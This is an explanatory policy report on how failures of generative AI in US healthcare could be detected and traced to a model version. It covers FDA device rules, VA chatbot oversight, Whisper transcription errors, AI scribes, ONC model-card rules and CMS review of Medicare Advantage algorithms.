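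Formal rules could be slow to arrive. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) draws a comparison with the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and led to key guidance only years later. In the meantime the agency made policy case by case, accepting the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. It might do the same here by asking individual applicants about their models and building a practice from those cases.

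The paper proposes evaluating "the final user-facing device", in the configuration that people will use, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, quotes this in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as one of the sentences its clients should build around. This is the right choice for safety, because patients encounter the whole product, and instructions or data sources can make a good model dangerous. It is less useful for attribution, because a failed test of the finished device doesn't show whether the model, the instructions or the data sources caused the failure.

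Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of model update: changes that the product maker starts, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside model developer. The options for handling them range from a note in the product maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Question 24 is about how product makers should detect and evaluate outside updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods.

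A change control plan might cover some updates. Hall Render sees a difficulty, because the plan has to describe changes in advance and a product maker may not know what the next version of a rented model will be like. The plan could still specify tests that any new version must pass, without describing the version itself.

### How much repeated testing would catch

The paper suggests three kinds of monitoring after a device goes on sale: rerunning the original tests from time to time, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. It also raises the question of whether AI "supervisory agents" could do part of this work, though they would need to be evaluated too. The FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for good monitoring afterward. Lenz doubts the agency would accept much more in practice,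 because it has floated similar trades for other devices and been reluctant to make them.

Retesting would work best for large changes. Suppose, though, that an update leads to a dangerous error in one conversation in 1,000. If a test of 500 cases resembles real use, the chance that it includes at least one error is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Running the same 500 cases again next month might turn up something new, because the model's answers vary, but it won't reveal an error that occurs only in a situation the cases leave out. Fresh conversations can include that situation. If clinicians review 200 of them each month, they have an 18% chance of finding the error in the first month and a 91% chance of finding it within a year. By then, a device that handles 50,000 conversations a month would have made the error about 600 times. These percentages assume that the clinicians recognise the error whenever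 they see it.

How the product maker records the test results also matters. If the FDA required 95% correct answers, a device that originally scored 98% could fall to 96% after an update and still pass. Someone trying to trace a fault would want to know about that drop, but a record showing only "passed" would omit it.

### When the developer updates the model

A hypothetical device runs on a rented model and tells patients whether their symptoms need urgent care. In the first case, the product maker has no pinned version and gets no notice when the model changes.

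1. The developer changes the model but keeps serving it under the same name.
2. The device begins to give different advice that day. The product maker's own software hasn't changed, so its version number stays the same.
3. The product maker doesn't review the change, because it doesn't know there has been one.
4. A few weeks later, the device tells a patient with chest pain to wait until morning. The patient has a heart attack, and the family complains.
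5. Engineers look for a recent change in their own code and find none. They send the patient's words to the model again and get safe advice, which proves little, since answers vary from one run to the next. They can't try the old model because it has gone.
6. The product maker reports the injury to the FDA with an unchanged version number and no identified cause.

Lenz explains that existing rules don't prevent this because the quality rules require new verification when a design changes, but a generative product can drift without any distinct change by its maker. According to UpDoc's clearance letter, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, and a device changed without one is adulterated and misbranded. The maker of the invented device may have been breaking that rule for weeks without knowing it.

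In the second case, the product maker has pinned its version and has a right to notice.

1. The developer releases the new version under a new name and announces when it will retire the old one.
2. The product maker stays on the old version and runs both through the tests that it used for clearance.
3. It decides whether the change needs a new 510(k), fits an approved change control plan, or needs only an internal record.
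4. It switches on a known date and stores the version name with every piece of advice.
5. When the family complains, engineers can see which version answered and send the same words to both versions many times, provided that the old one still runs.

The second case is much better for attribution. If the old version gives dangerous advice in 2 of 200 runs and the new version does so in 30 of 200, with everything else held constant, the update probably caused the increase.

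A pin doesn't protect against faulty servers, as Anthropic's bugs of August 2025 showed. It also keeps the old version's flaws in place until the product maker switches to a new one, and it lasts only as long as the developer keeps the old version running. The FDA received UpDoc's submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. If the invented device needed a new 510(k) and its review took as long, three months' notice would leave less than a week to test the new version and write the application. The product maker might then have to choose between using an uncleared model and withdrawing the device.

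Without a pinned model version, a product maker could at least try to detect changes. In October 2024, Innolitics published questions for the FDA, including one about rerunning a performance test every night in case a cloud supplier changed a model unexpectedly. A sudden drop in performance would date the change to within a day, which would help an investigator, but the test would miss any change that didn't affect its cases.

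In either sequence, no one has to tell the FDA on the day the model changes. If the product maker has pinned the model version, the agency would hear beforehand only if the maker concluded that it needed a new submission.

### Hospitals and doctors want the makers held responsible

The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November 2026, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. Some of these comments came from the healthcare provider groups whose lobbying Vaidya reported.

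When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, medical groups argued that manufacturers should be responsible for reporting, while patients wanted stronger reporting in general, according to Healthcare Dive. The AHA told the agency that bias, hallucinations and drift were "not yet fully accounted for" in the rules for devices. But it also proposed that manufacturers with detailed monitoring plans should get clearance more smoothly, and it wanted any new standards to apply only to AI devices, according to 24x7.

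The providers have a strong argument that the makers can best evaluate these tools, because a hospital can't inspect a model's training or run thousands of tests before each shift. But device law already makes the product maker responsible for the finished device, so holding "technology companies" responsible would do little for attribution unless it also reached the model developer. Hospitals also know what happened to the patient afterwards, which neither the product maker nor the model developer does. If all responsibility moved to the companies, hospital staff might come to see reporting as someone else's job and do less of it.

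Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen. She said hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

### Industry wants proportionate rules

Device companies answered the 2025 request by asking the FDA to use its existing frameworks. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, had already argued that the agency's powers before and after sale were sufficient for generative AI. The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted the FDA to update its pathways. In its letter, the CTA, a trade association for technology companies, asked the FDA to check existing oversight first and avoid overly restrictive requirements, but accepted that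 the existing device rules would probably need meaningful adaptation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) gave more detailed reasons in its reply to the discussion paper. It supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how harmful a wrong answer would be. But it objects to letting that judgement become an unofficial classification system, in which small differences in how companies describe their devices lead to very different requirements. It warns that companies might then design products around the boundaries rather than the risks. It also asks for tests tied to specific clinical tasks and for standards developed jointly by the FDA and industry. It argues that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment.

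These are reasonable objections to a clumsy approval system. They are weaker against a requirement to record which model version a device used, since that would apply equally to every product and wouldn't require anyone to judge the product's risk. The Chamber's members include both device manufacturers and foundation model providers, whose interests differ on updates. Manufacturers benefit when providers give long notice and keep old versions running, but providers bear the cost of both.

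### Would a master file help after an incident?

The discussion paper's main idea for getting information from model developers is the foundation model master file. A developer would voluntarily send the FDA confidential information about a model, and product makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it in MedTech Dive to a drug arrangement in which the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the product maker would still have to prove that its device was safe.

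The FDA already accepts master files for other device components. Innolitics reports that the agency suggested using one for a rented model in 2024, during talks about a product. A developer could probably submit such a file now.

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes the proposed file as something for the FDA to consult during premarket review. Most of its proposed contents would be useful later too, though seldom sufficient:

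| Proposed content | Use after an incident |
|---|---|
| Architecture and origin of the training data | Suggests possible causes, such as a group of patients missing from the data |
| Supported uses, known limitations and failure modes | Shows whether the developer already knew of the problem |
| Results on health tests, including for subgroups | Gives a baseline, if someone reruns the same tests on the same version |
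| Safety guardrails | Helps explain refusals and missing warnings |
| Commitments to give notice of updates | Shows what notice the developer promised, but not when it changed the model |
| Availability of audit logs | Shows whether records exist, but doesn't contain them |

An investigator would most want to know which model version answered a particular patient on a particular day, and to have that version to test. A master file written before approval can't supply either. An amendment to the file might also go unread for months, because the FDA ordinarily reads a master file only when an application refers to it. The file is also confidential, so if it described a known failure that matched an incident, the product maker investigating that incident couldn't read the description unless the developer agreed.

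The permissions might be more useful than the file's contents. Each product maker would need the developer's authorisation to refer to the file, so the FDA would build up a record of which devices relied on which developer's model. If three cleared devices began to miss chest pain in the same month, an official could check whether all three had referred to the same file. Neither the current list of AI devices nor the report form allows that check. The record would cover only devices whose makers used the file, and it would be reliable only if those makers told the FDA when they switched to another model.

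Developers might not take part. Question 25 says they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medicine may be a small part of a developer's business, and the developer might worry that describing supported medical uses to the FDA would look like evidence that it intended its model for medicine. Innolitics is more hopeful, and thinks disclosure could help developers win device makers as customers. That gives developers a commercial reason to help those customers through approval, but the reason would be much weaker once a patient has been hurt and the developer may be facing a lawsuit.

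## What happens when a clinical AI tool is not a medical device?

Much of the clinical software that runs on general-purpose models isn't legally a medical device, including most programs that write up consultations and the chatbots that hospitals give their staff. When one of these fails, nobody has to tell the FDA. What anyone learns about the failure depends on the hospital, researchers, and federal disclosure rules that the government is about to withdraw.

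### Where device law stops

In December 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) quotes the statute, section 520(o)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in full. In simplified form, it excludes software intended for these purposes:

| Purpose | Example | Main condition |
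|---|---|---|
| Running a healthcare facility | Appointments, billing | None |
| Encouraging a healthy lifestyle | An app for managing stress | No connection with diagnosing or treating disease |
| Keeping patient records | An electronic chart | Federal certification, and no interpreting of records to diagnose or treat |
| Moving or displaying test results | A viewer for laboratory results | No interpreting of the results |
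| Advising health professionals | A list of treatment options | The professional can check the basis for the advice |

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, don't clearly fit any row. The exclusion for records covers software that does the job of a paper chart, but a scribe also composes text. Its maker can still argue that the scribe only writes down what people said, so it has no medical purpose and isn't a device. That argument gets weaker if the scribe also suggests a diagnosis.

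The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that a tool advising professionals has to meet to stay outside device law. The tool can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It has to work from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other or with patients. It has to support the professional's judgement without directing it, and the professional has to be able to review the reasons for each recommendation. A single potassium result is an acceptable input, for example, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor makes the software a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device, because a doctor has no time to check the reasoning. Software that advises patients rather than professionals also remains a device, which is consistent with the FDA's decision to review UpDoc.

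Until January 2026, the FDA's guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one answer rather than a list of options. A specific output or directive still makes software a device in principle, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirements of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this perhaps the most significant change in the guidance, "but also a bit confusing". The duty to report injuries comes from the same Act, so the FDA presumably won't enforce that either.

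The guidance illustrates the new line with pairs of similar products:

| The FDA intends to leave alone | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
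| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic back pain | Picks one for acute back pain after an injury |

Language models can do everything in the left-hand column, since every task there involves reading text and numbers and writing a recommendation. The American Hospital Association supports the change and wants it made permanent, according to its letter to the FDA (AHA, 2026).

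The condition that doctors can review the reasons for a suggestion is harder for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, and of the data it relied on. In one FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because doctors can't see whether the maker kept its development and validation data separate. A company that rents a general-purpose model seldom knows what data the model was trained on. It could show the passage from a clinical guideline that supports each suggestion, and the FDA does accept alternative approaches, but displaying a passage doesn't prove that the model used it. On a strict reading, many decision-support products built on language models would be devices. But the maker applies the test first, and if it decides that its product isn't a device, it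 doesn't have to ask the FDA to confirm that.

Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) gives examples of wellness claims that keep a product outside device regulation, such as helping people relax or lose weight. Under the FDA's January 2026 policy, such a product may also estimate blood pressure or blood glucose if the output is solely for wellness. It may display a message that seeing a professional could help, provided the message doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. The AHA objects that neither patients nor doctors would know what to do with such a message. A wrong message would also be hard to recognise, because it wouldn't identify what the product had detected.

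### What the FDA hears about software it doesn't regulate

Congress requires the FDA to publish a report every two years on the benefits and risks of the excluded software. The 2024 edition drew on interviews, published research, public comments and adverse-event reports from July 2022 to July 2024. Only one adverse-event report involved administrative software, and nobody was hurt. A radiology scheduling program had failed to put an exam in the right queue after a user moved to another exam without saving.

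The FDA found more benefits than risks overall, but acknowledged that "adverse events may be underrepresented" because nobody has to report them. Researchers have reasons to publish a study of a tool that works, while a hospital that finds a dangerous flaw can fix it or switch the tool off without reporting it. Comparing published benefits with voluntarily reported harms therefore can't show which is greater.

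The next edition is due in 2026. In July, the FDA asked for comments on patient safety by 13 August (FDA, *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions*, 2026). A comment period can bring in opinions and a few cases, but it can't replace a steady flow of reports in which an analyst could notice a sudden rise in cases.

### Two chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides healthcare to US military veterans through its Veterans Health Administration. Because it runs its own hospitals, AI teams and reporting system, it ought to be better placed than most to notice a faulty tool. In October 2025, the department's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, began examining the VA's use of generative AI.

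Staff could use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor could paste in clinical information, type a request, and copy the result into the patient's record. The department couldn't measure how often this happened. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the full report published in June, gives only indirect evidence. One online forum about the tools had 10,997 active users in 90 days. The inspectors also found 135 prompts in an app where staff shared them, and 79 of these were clinical. Of the 79, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 were for summarising.

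Federal agencies have to apply safeguards to AI they classify as "high-impact", which includes AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on health or safety. The VA didn't classify either chat tool as high-impact. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text, such as an entry in a patient's record.

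The VA was also piloting an ambient AI scribe, which, unlike the chat tools, it had classified as high-impact. The scribe therefore had to be tested before use, assessed for its likely effects, and checked continually for harm. Most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared asked the chat tools to do much the same work as the scribe. The VA had in effect classified the tools by what their makers had designed them for, so the safeguards didn't apply when doctors used a general tool for the same work.

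The VA does apply the high-impact label to other AI tools. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that the department classified 215 of its 367 listed AI uses that way. After the inspector general's first warning, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. Even if that is true, it may not help much, because a doctor who relies on a summary may have no reason to suspect that something is missing from it.

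### No one had told the patient-safety centre

The job of the VA's National Center for Patient Safety includes overseeing how VA hospitals learn from errors. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum published in January before the full report, found that the teams introducing the chat tools hadn't coordinated with the centre. Two small groups, the National AI Institute (which had three staff) and the chief AI officer's team, ran the work through an informal collaboration.

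The centre's own AI lead had tried to get involved, but told the inspectors that one meeting with the digital health office and several attempts to make contact had not produced a joint working group. Policy was also a factor. One AI leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", in line with White House instructions to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI. The inspectors pointed out that those instructions also require safeguards in proportion to the risks.

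The January memorandum warned that the health administration had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VA staff record errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which the department shares with the military health service. The system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. For the June report, the inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

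The tools may have caused errors that weren't recorded as involving AI. The form had no category for AI, and the centre's AI lead explained that a safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient, without mentioning a chat tool. For example, a wrong dose copied from an AI summary could be recorded as a medication error. The VA also couldn't tell afterwards which notes AI had helped to write, so investigators couldn't find those notes and check them.

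In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, its partner in the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but got no formal decision. After the January memorandum, the VA gave the centre a seat on an AI committee, and the centre planned to add an AI category with the agency's help and to teach staff to report events involving AI.

The inspector general made three recommendations in June. The health administration should:

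1. define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks;
2. evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chat tools;
3. build AI into its existing patient-safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

The under secretary for health agreed with the last two and "in principle" with the first, and set a target date of April 2027 for all three. The plans include testing before use, ongoing monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use.

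These measures should help the VA detect failures more than trace their causes. An AI category would let the VA count incidents, but it wouldn't separate a fault in the model behind VA GPT from a badly written prompt. The VA didn't test or approve the prompts, so a doctor who wrote one was doing part of a product maker's job, and two doctors using the same model could get notes of very different quality. To tell whether the model or the prompt was at fault, an investigator would need the prompt, the clinical information entered, the output and the model version.

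In their own work, the inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals.

### Whisper and the deleted recordings

In the best-known failure of an AI model in medical documentation, the original recordings were no longer available. OpenAI had released the speech-to-text model, Whisper, in September 2022 and published its weights so that anyone could build on it. Whisper sometimes added words that nobody had spoken.

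In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) measured how often OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, invents text. In the spring of 2023, they sent OpenAI's service 13,140 short audio segments from recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented text tends to change from one run to the next, they ran the segments twice, looked for passages that differed, and checked those by hand. They found inventions in 187 segments, about 1.4%. Around 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for example by adding violence or making up facts about people. Whisper invented text somewhat more often for speakers with aphasia, whose speech tends to contain longer pauses.

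The study also came close to showing that Whisper itself was at fault. When the researchers ran the same 187 segments through speech recognisers from several other companies, they found no comparable inventions. The comparison slightly favours the competitors, because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures and the other systems might have failed on different ones. Still, it rules out the possibility that the recordings were too poor for any system to handle. The researchers also reran the segments through Whisper in December 2023, and most of the inventions had disappeared, presumably because OpenAI had changed the service. Anyone who started investigating then could easily have concluded that there was no problem.

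In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that the company Nabla had built its AI scribe on OpenAI's Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using the scribe, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed about seven million visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla said that it had fine-tuned the model on medical language, that it knew Whisper could invent text, and that clinicians had to review and approve the notes. It also said that it erased the original audio for data safety.

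A note from such a scribe passes through several stages. A microphone records the visit, one model turns the speech into a transcript, a second model usually turns the transcript into a draft note, and the doctor edits and signs it. A false statement can enter at any stage. Suppose that a signed note lists a blood thinner that the patient insists they have never taken:

| What survives | What an investigator could establish |
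|---|---|
| The signed note | That the statement is false, if the pharmacy's records support the patient |
| The note and the AI's draft | Whether the doctor added the drug or failed to remove it |
| Those and the transcript | Whether the drug first appeared in the transcript or in the summary |
| All of those and the audio | Whether someone said it, or the transcription model misheard or invented it |

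Without the audio, investigators who find the drug in the transcript can't tell whether the patient misspoke, a relative mentioned their own prescription, or Whisper made it up. They can't run the recording through the model again, or through a competitor's, as Koenecke and colleagues did. Deleting the audio also makes errors harder to detect, since a doctor who is unsure about a sentence can't listen again, and the company can't check a random sample of visits to estimate its error rate.

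None of this shows that the scribe harmed a patient. The Associated Press did not document any injury from it, Nabla had altered the model, and the error rate for short speech segments in a research archive may not apply to medical visits. Outsiders couldn't check whether the rate in those visits was higher or lower because the audio was no longer available.

Nabla had a legitimate reason to delete the recordings. Audio of medical visits is extremely sensitive, and a store of seven million recordings would be a target for theft and legal action. A company could instead keep recordings for a few weeks, or keep a small sample with patients' permission. A sample would be enough to measure how often each stage adds errors, but it would rarely help with a particular patient's complaint, which may arrive months after the visit.

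### Who finds the errors in AI notes

Later evidence on AI notes has come mainly from people who were looking for errors and still had the source material. VA OIG cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, some of whom worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes against the consultation transcripts. About 1.5% of the sentences contained invented material, and the reviewers rated 44% of those as major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out about 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major.

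The share of sentences with a major invention is small:

0.015 × 0.44 = 0.0066, or about one sentence in 150

But if a typical note has 20 sentences and the inventions are spread evenly, about one draft in eight contains a major one. The average covers 18 experimental set-ups, some worse than anything a company would sell. The researchers reduced major errors by improving the prompts and the workflow, so the rate depends on those as well as the model, which makes the VA's untested prompts more of a concern.

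Doctors notice some of these errors themselves. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe or neither. The two scribes drafted notes for roughly 15,000 visits. In a survey, doctors reported that both made clinically significant mistakes "occasionally". The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

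The doctors may have corrected the rest before signing, which is how the makers intend the products to work. But corrections normally go unreported. If an update doubled the number of invented drugs, doctors might spend more time deleting them for months before any patient was hurt, and nobody outside the clinic would know. A scribe's maker could detect the increase by comparing drafts with signed notes, if it kept both. A sudden rise in corrections across many hospitals on the same day would be strong evidence of a faulty update. No rule requires the maker to check for this or to tell anyone what it finds.

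### Incident reports and the price of confidentiality

Most hospitals have an internal system where staff record errors and near misses. A typical report describes what happened, where and when, how badly it affected the patient, and what the reporter thinks contributed. Managers use serious reports to start a root cause analysis, in which a team works backwards from the harm to the conditions that allowed it. If the team knows that AI wrote part of the chart, it can ask whether that text contributed to the harm. The VA's patient-safety centre told the inspectors that its teams need to recognise AI as a contributing factor in these analyses.

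Hospitals can also send reports to a patient safety organisation, which collects them from many providers and looks for patterns. Congress created the scheme in 2005 because people report more honestly when nobody can use their reports against them. The law makes material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation privileged and confidential, so courts and regulators usually can't demand it. The organisations can pass data to a national network without identifying the people or hospitals involved, and a federal agency publishes common forms to make the data comparable.

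The privilege protects the report but not the facts behind it. A patient's chart remains an ordinary record that a regulator with the right powers can obtain. But the regulator has to know which chart to request, which the confidential report would have shown. A patient safety organisation could hold 40 reports about one AI scribe while the FDA and the FTC have none.

The law does let hospitals share confidential material with the FDA if it concerns a product that the FDA regulates. That exception would cover a faulty heart monitor, but it may well not cover a scribe or chat tool that isn't a device, so the legal definition of a device limits voluntary sharing as well as mandatory reporting. An organisation can still publish findings that don't identify anyone. ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.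 Such a list warns hospitals, but a regulator can't use it to trace incidents to a model version.

Weakening the confidentiality would probably discourage reporting. A nurse who thinks a report might end up in a lawsuit may not write it, and then neither the hospital nor the regulator learns about the failure. It would be less risky to share only the product, its version and the date. Those facts don't identify the nurse or the patient, and they are most of what an analyst needs to spot a faulty update.

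A few reporting systems are starting to include AI. ECRI accepts reports about it, and the VA plans to add a category for it. According to VA OIG, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance in September 2025 that recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. If blinding removed only the names of people and hospitals, it would not make it harder to attribute failures to a product. If it also removed the product's name, the reports would show little more than that AI had caused problems.

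### The label that is coming off

Hospitals did gain one source of information about built-in AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some federal programmes, so ONC's conditions apply to most of the market. In 2023, ONC finalised a rule called HTI-1. According to Healthcare Dive, the rule required developers to let certain users see how an AI tool should be used, its known risks, and how the developer maintains and updates it.

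The requirement took effect in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to offer its users 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and funded the tool, the patients it was meant for, the data it was trained on, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks. People often call the list a model card, after the documents AI companies publish about their models.

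In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model cards in HTI-5, a wider deregulatory rule. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI and said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven.

ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. The final version eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*, and Nonalgorithmic reports that it also removes the duty to manage risks. In other respects ONC retreated. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the rule as significantly scaled back, and Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes only 14 criteria. Under the text of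 the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication on 28 October, and a few on 1 January 2027. The old requirements therefore still formally applied in early December 2026.

ONC's complaint about usefulness has some merit. A busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 items before responding to an alert, and after less than two years there was little evidence either way on whether the cards prevented harm. The cards would have been more useful to a hospital's safety team after something went wrong. A team that found its sepsis alert missing half the cases could have looked up the developer's reported performance and checked whether the training data included patients like its own.

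The cards were less useful for tracing a fault to a general-purpose model. None of the 31 attributes was the name or version of an underlying model, and the information went to the software's users, but nobody had to send it to the FDA. The rule also applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified software (Covington, 2026). It did not cover a chat tool such as Copilot, or a scribe that a hospital bought separately. ONC could have closed much of the gap in tracing faults by adding two fields to a form that developers already had to fill in.

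After the change, a hospital that wants these details has to get them from the vendor by contract, which will probably be easier for a large hospital group than for a rural clinic.

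## Can CMS see a model failure in coverage and payment decisions?

Software can also hurt patients by helping an insurer refuse needed care. In Medicare, evidence of such refusals goes to CMS, which receives far more data than the FDA. Nearly all of that data describes what insurers decided or paid for rather than the software involved.

Medicare has two main parts. In Original Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals through regional contractors that process the claims. In Medicare Advantage, which covers more than half of the people in Medicare, CMS pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member, and the insurers decide which care to cover under Medicare's rules. They often require prior authorisation, so a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient.

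### What reaches CMS

| Source | What CMS can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and plans' treatment records | Care that patients received | Care that patients gave up on after a refusal |
| Plans' yearly totals | Requests approved, denied and overturned on appeal | The service, or the software that reviewed the request |
| Appeals | The file of a denial that someone contested | Denials that nobody contested |
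| Complaints | Delays, confusing letters, apparent mistakes | Whether software played a part |
| Audits of plans | A sample of case files, checked against the rules | What the software recommended, unless the plan kept it |
| Hospital inspections | Whether a hospital meets safety conditions and tracks its errors | AI errors that the hospital's own incident system missed |

The yearly totals are the broadest data on refusals. The research group KFF used them to calculate that Medicare Advantage plans decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and denied 3.2 million (6.4%). People appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those appealed.

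People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, or a relative or doctor with time to help. We can therefore infer little from appeals about the 88% of denials that were not appealed, and can't conclude that four in five of all denials are wrong. A software fault that mostly affected patients without anyone to help them appeal might barely show up in appeals.

### What a plan has to show an auditor

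CMS finalised its main rule on coverage decisions in April 2023, and plans had to follow it from January 2024. A plan must apply Original Medicare's criteria. It can add its own only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them. It must also consider each patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An older regulation requires a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites this regulation as a guardrail for AI.

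CMS explained how this applies to algorithms in a memo of 6 February 2024. Plans may use them to assist with decisions, but an algorithm that relies on "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history" breaks the rules, according to a passage quoted by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The plan is responsible for making sure its software complies (Heart Rhythm Society, 2024). In one of the memo's examples, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing home, but it can't stop paying just because the predicted date has arrived.

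In an audit, CMS gets a list of the plan's decisions, picks a sample and reads the files. The file for a denial should show which criteria the plan applied, what the patient's records contained and who reviewed the case. Neither the rule nor the memo requires the file to name a model or its version.

Suppose a plan uses a general-purpose model to summarize an 80-page medical record in one page. The summary leaves out a recent fall, and a doctor who reads only the summary denies a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. The case file would contain the full record, the right criteria and a doctor's signature. An auditor who read all 80 pages might see that the denial was wrong, but would probably blame the doctor unless the plan had also kept the summary.

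In November 2024, CMS proposed a rule specifically about AI, which would have required plans to ensure equitable access to services whether people or automated systems made the decisions. It left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025. The changes that took effect in 2026 are about speed and openness. Plans now have seven days to decide a standard request, must give a specific reason for each denial, and must publish figures on their decisions.

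### Who noticed nH Predict

The best-known dispute over an algorithm in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient with millions of past patients and predicts how long they will need care after leaving hospital. It isn't a general-purpose model, so the case is useful here only for showing how much CMS's data can reveal about an algorithm.

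Reporters drew public attention to the tool before CMS did. The news site STAT published its first investigation of algorithmic denials in March 2023, 11 months before the CMS memo (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2024). STAT later reported that managers had pressed naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. In November 2023, families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, and House members urged CMS to look into plans' use of algorithms, according to Reed Smith. *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Manatt, describes the memo as an apparent response to the lawsuits.

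In April 2022, the health department's inspector general estimated that 13% of the prior authorisation requests that plans denied had met Medicare's coverage rules. Requests for stays in rehabilitation and nursing facilities were prominent among them. But the estimate came from an expert review of a sample of case files, which couldn't show that one company's algorithm might be behind many of the denials.

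The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors and that the tool has an error rate of 90%. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals would be very weak evidence about the 99,800 denials that weren't appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan a patient's care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

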